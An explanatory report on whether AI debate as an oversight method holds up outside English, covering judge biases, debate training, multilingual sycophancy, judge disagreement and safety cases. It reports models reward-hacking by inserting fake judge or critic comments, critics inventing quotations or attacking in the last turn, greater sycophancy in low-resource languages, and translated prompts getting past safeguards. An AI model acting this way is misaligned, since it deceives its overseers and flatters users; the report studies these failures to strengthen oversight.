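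People make systematic errors too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people fluent in English judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. They did not test whether people are easier to sway in a second language.

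### Training with debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to argue about stories and reported an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Later experiments test whether debate also improves a model's answers.

The best evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning rewards by exploiting a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, the model also played a critic, which earned a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

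Without the critic, the model learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge or the critic had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

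The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. A multilingual experiment would have to set this limit separately for each language.

Two of the findings suggest what might go wrong when a judge reads a language poorly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, reward hacking set in sooner. They concluded that ways of fooling a judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. A model might therefore learn a trick from a few Swahili debates and use it in many others, though nobody has tested this.

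Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, had less success protecting the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. Solutions improved more with debate than with consultancy, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer format, it agreed with the solver and then attacked the solution in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single run of each protocol, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

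Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to each programming problem and keeping the one the judge rated highest. Without a critic, this selection lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The test covered only ten problems.

None of these experiments compares languages, so there is no direct evidence of how debate training works outside English. The cost of running such a comparison is one obstacle, but not a prohibitive one. Wells and colleagues estimate that one of their runs cost about $250. At that rate, three runs each of debate and consultancy in ten languages would cost about $15,000, or more if some languages need more tokens for the same text.

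### Does honesty trained in English carry over?

A developer might train with debate only in English, where the judge is most reliable, and hope that the model becomes honest in every language. Research on other kinds of safety training gives some reason to doubt that this would work. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that safety behaviour learned in high-resource languages often weakens in low-resource ones. In a 2023 study it cites, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. The review describes similar weaknesses in newer models. Most of the studies attribute them to a shortage of text in those languages during the model's initial training.

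Refusing a harmful request is different from answering honestly, and sycophancy is closer to what debate is meant to prevent. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, using prompts in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then checked which reply the model gave a higher probability per token.

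Compared with high-resource languages, all six models favoured agreement 11 to 36 percentage points more often in Khmer, Lao, Burmese and two other languages that rarely appear in such training. But Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose developers had focused on additional languages, showed almost no difference between high-resource languages and a group of 14 that the study classes as low-resource, including Hindi and Tamil. The gap therefore seems to depend on whether training covers a language, and developers can change that coverage. The size of the gap is less certain, because awkward translations could make one reply more probable than the other for reasons unrelated to honesty.

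*Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) reports that four models were 12 to 16 points more sycophantic on Hindi prompts adapted to Indian culture than on English ones. Translation accounted for about 2 points of the difference and cultural adaptation for 14. With 50 prompts, 2 points is a single prompt, so the language effect could be zero. Testing a model on translated English questions could therefore miss most of the increase in sycophancy.

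A model may also defer to a user because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats this as a separate failure from sycophancy and studies both in six languages. Debate training might reduce deference in Khmer, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned.

Studies of models' internal workings give mixed evidence on whether models represent concepts the same way across languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the patterns a model uses to represent harm in English. In *Rift* (2026), a detector trained on a model's internal activity during English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in four other languages. A model may therefore represent lying similarly across languages and still lie more often in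 some of them.

### How an average hides a weak language

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are in English, where debate gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and 10% are in another language, where it does so 65% of the time. Overall accuracy is

0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 65% = 78.5%

which is only 1.5 points below the English figure. If the judge merely guessed in the second language, the average would still be 77%.

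A random audit would probably miss the gap as well. Of 200 randomly chosen verdicts, about 20 would be in the second language, and an accuracy of 65% measured on 20 verdicts has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points. With 400 verdicts in that language, the margin falls to about 5 points. Developers therefore need to sample each language separately and report accuracy by language.

### A test by governments in ten languages

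*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes how government institutes from several countries compared AI and human verdicts on responses from two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes gave the models prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to override the models' instructions. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language then labelled the same responses.

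The AI and human labels differed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Labels that differed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The figures for English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili were 5% or lower. Scarce data cannot explain this ranking, since Japanese is a high-resource language and Swahili is not. Some of the differences may come from the test itself. The Cantonese set left out attempts to override instructions, the category that caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. Each language also had its own small group of annotators, and some groups may have been stricter than others.

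The most common disagreement involved responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The AI judge often accepted these because of the warning. Because this error is systematic, a model trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to add a warning and still give harmful information. The exercise did not include debate, where an opponent could have pointed out the harmful information.

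### Who can judge in a low-resource language?

An AI judge can be tested on questions with known answers, but someone who reads the language still has to check the questions. Human judges are also needed when nobody knows the answer in advance, or when people make the final decision. These judges must read the language well and understand the subject, but must not already know the answer.

Such people are hard to find for many languages. Most languages in the joint exercise had few reviewers, even with government support. Shah and colleagues relied on two volunteers per language, mostly graduate students they knew. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found no Indigenous American or Pacific Island languages in the 33 papers it reviewed, and only three from sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba). It advises researchers to record their evaluators' language skills and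 subject knowledge.

The shortage of judges matters more if debate works best with several of them. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate method for human judges was a weighted vote among several people, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A developer who needs five judges for each debate may find them easily in English but not in Lao.

### Practical choices and their costs

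The most basic precaution is to validate debate separately in each language. Developers can start with a simple test that involves no debates. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so developers can have both models classify the same solutions as right or wrong in each language. If the critic is no better than the judge in Amharic, for example, debate is unlikely to help in that language.

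Full validation takes longer. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, 400 human judgments in one language would take 100 hours and cost $1,800, before translation and recruitment. Finding out whether debate's advantage has shrunk would require about 1,850 judgments under each protocol in the first section's example, or 925 hours and $16,650 for the new language alone. A developer may reasonably settle for knowing that debate is accurate enough in a language without knowing exactly how its advantage compares with English.

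Developers can also set a separate confidence threshold for each language, so that the judge accepts answers only when its error rate is low enough. Speakers of some languages would receive fewer automatic answers, as in Yao and colleagues' test of voice-assistant requests. Each threshold needs its own labelled data, and new versions of the judge may need new thresholds.

People can review answers that fall below the threshold, and Vij and colleagues recommend finding ways to flag borderline cases automatically. If a service produces 10,000 answers a month in a language and flags 20% of them, spending 15 minutes on each flagged answer takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time reviewers. Flagging will not catch mistakes that the judge makes confidently, such as accepting a harmful answer because it starts with a warning, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the answers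 that the judge accepted.

If debate fails validation in a language and reviewers are unavailable, a developer can restrict the model to low-risk tasks in that language, or translate the debate into English if the translation passes its own tests. The developer could also consider consultancy if it proves more accurate than debate in that language. Withdrawing the model from the language avoids relying on bad verdicts, but speakers lose a service that others have, and some may turn to a less carefully tested model.

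### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their argument has four main claims: training has taught the model to debate well, debating well requires mostly correct answers, the model stays honest after deployment, and the remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm. They say nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind, even without considering other languages.

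The first claim would need evidence that the model has learned to debate well in each language. Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never rewards them. In a language with few training debates, a model could also miss good strategies for lack of practice.

The second claim depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they ask for a limit on systematic ones. They propose trial debates, including some on questions with known answers. A multilingual case would need such trials in every language it covers. In their design, an AI model imitates human judges to save time, so developers would have to show both that the people judge well and that the model imitates them accurately. The 18.9% disagreement in Japanese suggests that accurate imitation cannot be assumed, although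 the AI judge in the joint exercise was not trained to imitate the annotators.

To support the third claim, the developer would keep running debates on the model's answers after deployment and retrain the model regularly. A rarely used language provides little data for this. If it accounts for 1% of 10,000 answers between updates, the developer has only 100 debates to detect a decline. If the judge is right in 65% of those debates, the margin of error is about 9 points.

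The fourth claim has the same weakness as the pooled average. Suppose the case allows errors in 5% of answers. If 3% of answers were in one language, all of them could be wrong and the system would still meet the limit with an error rate of 2% in the other languages. That may be acceptable for a research agent, where the total number of errors matters most. In a public service, one group of users would never receive a correct answer, so the case would need a separate limit for each language.

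Developers would also have to update the safety case as the system changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for justifying a finished system instead of managing its risks throughout its life. Adding a language is one change that should prompt an update, because Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even when the training text is harmless.
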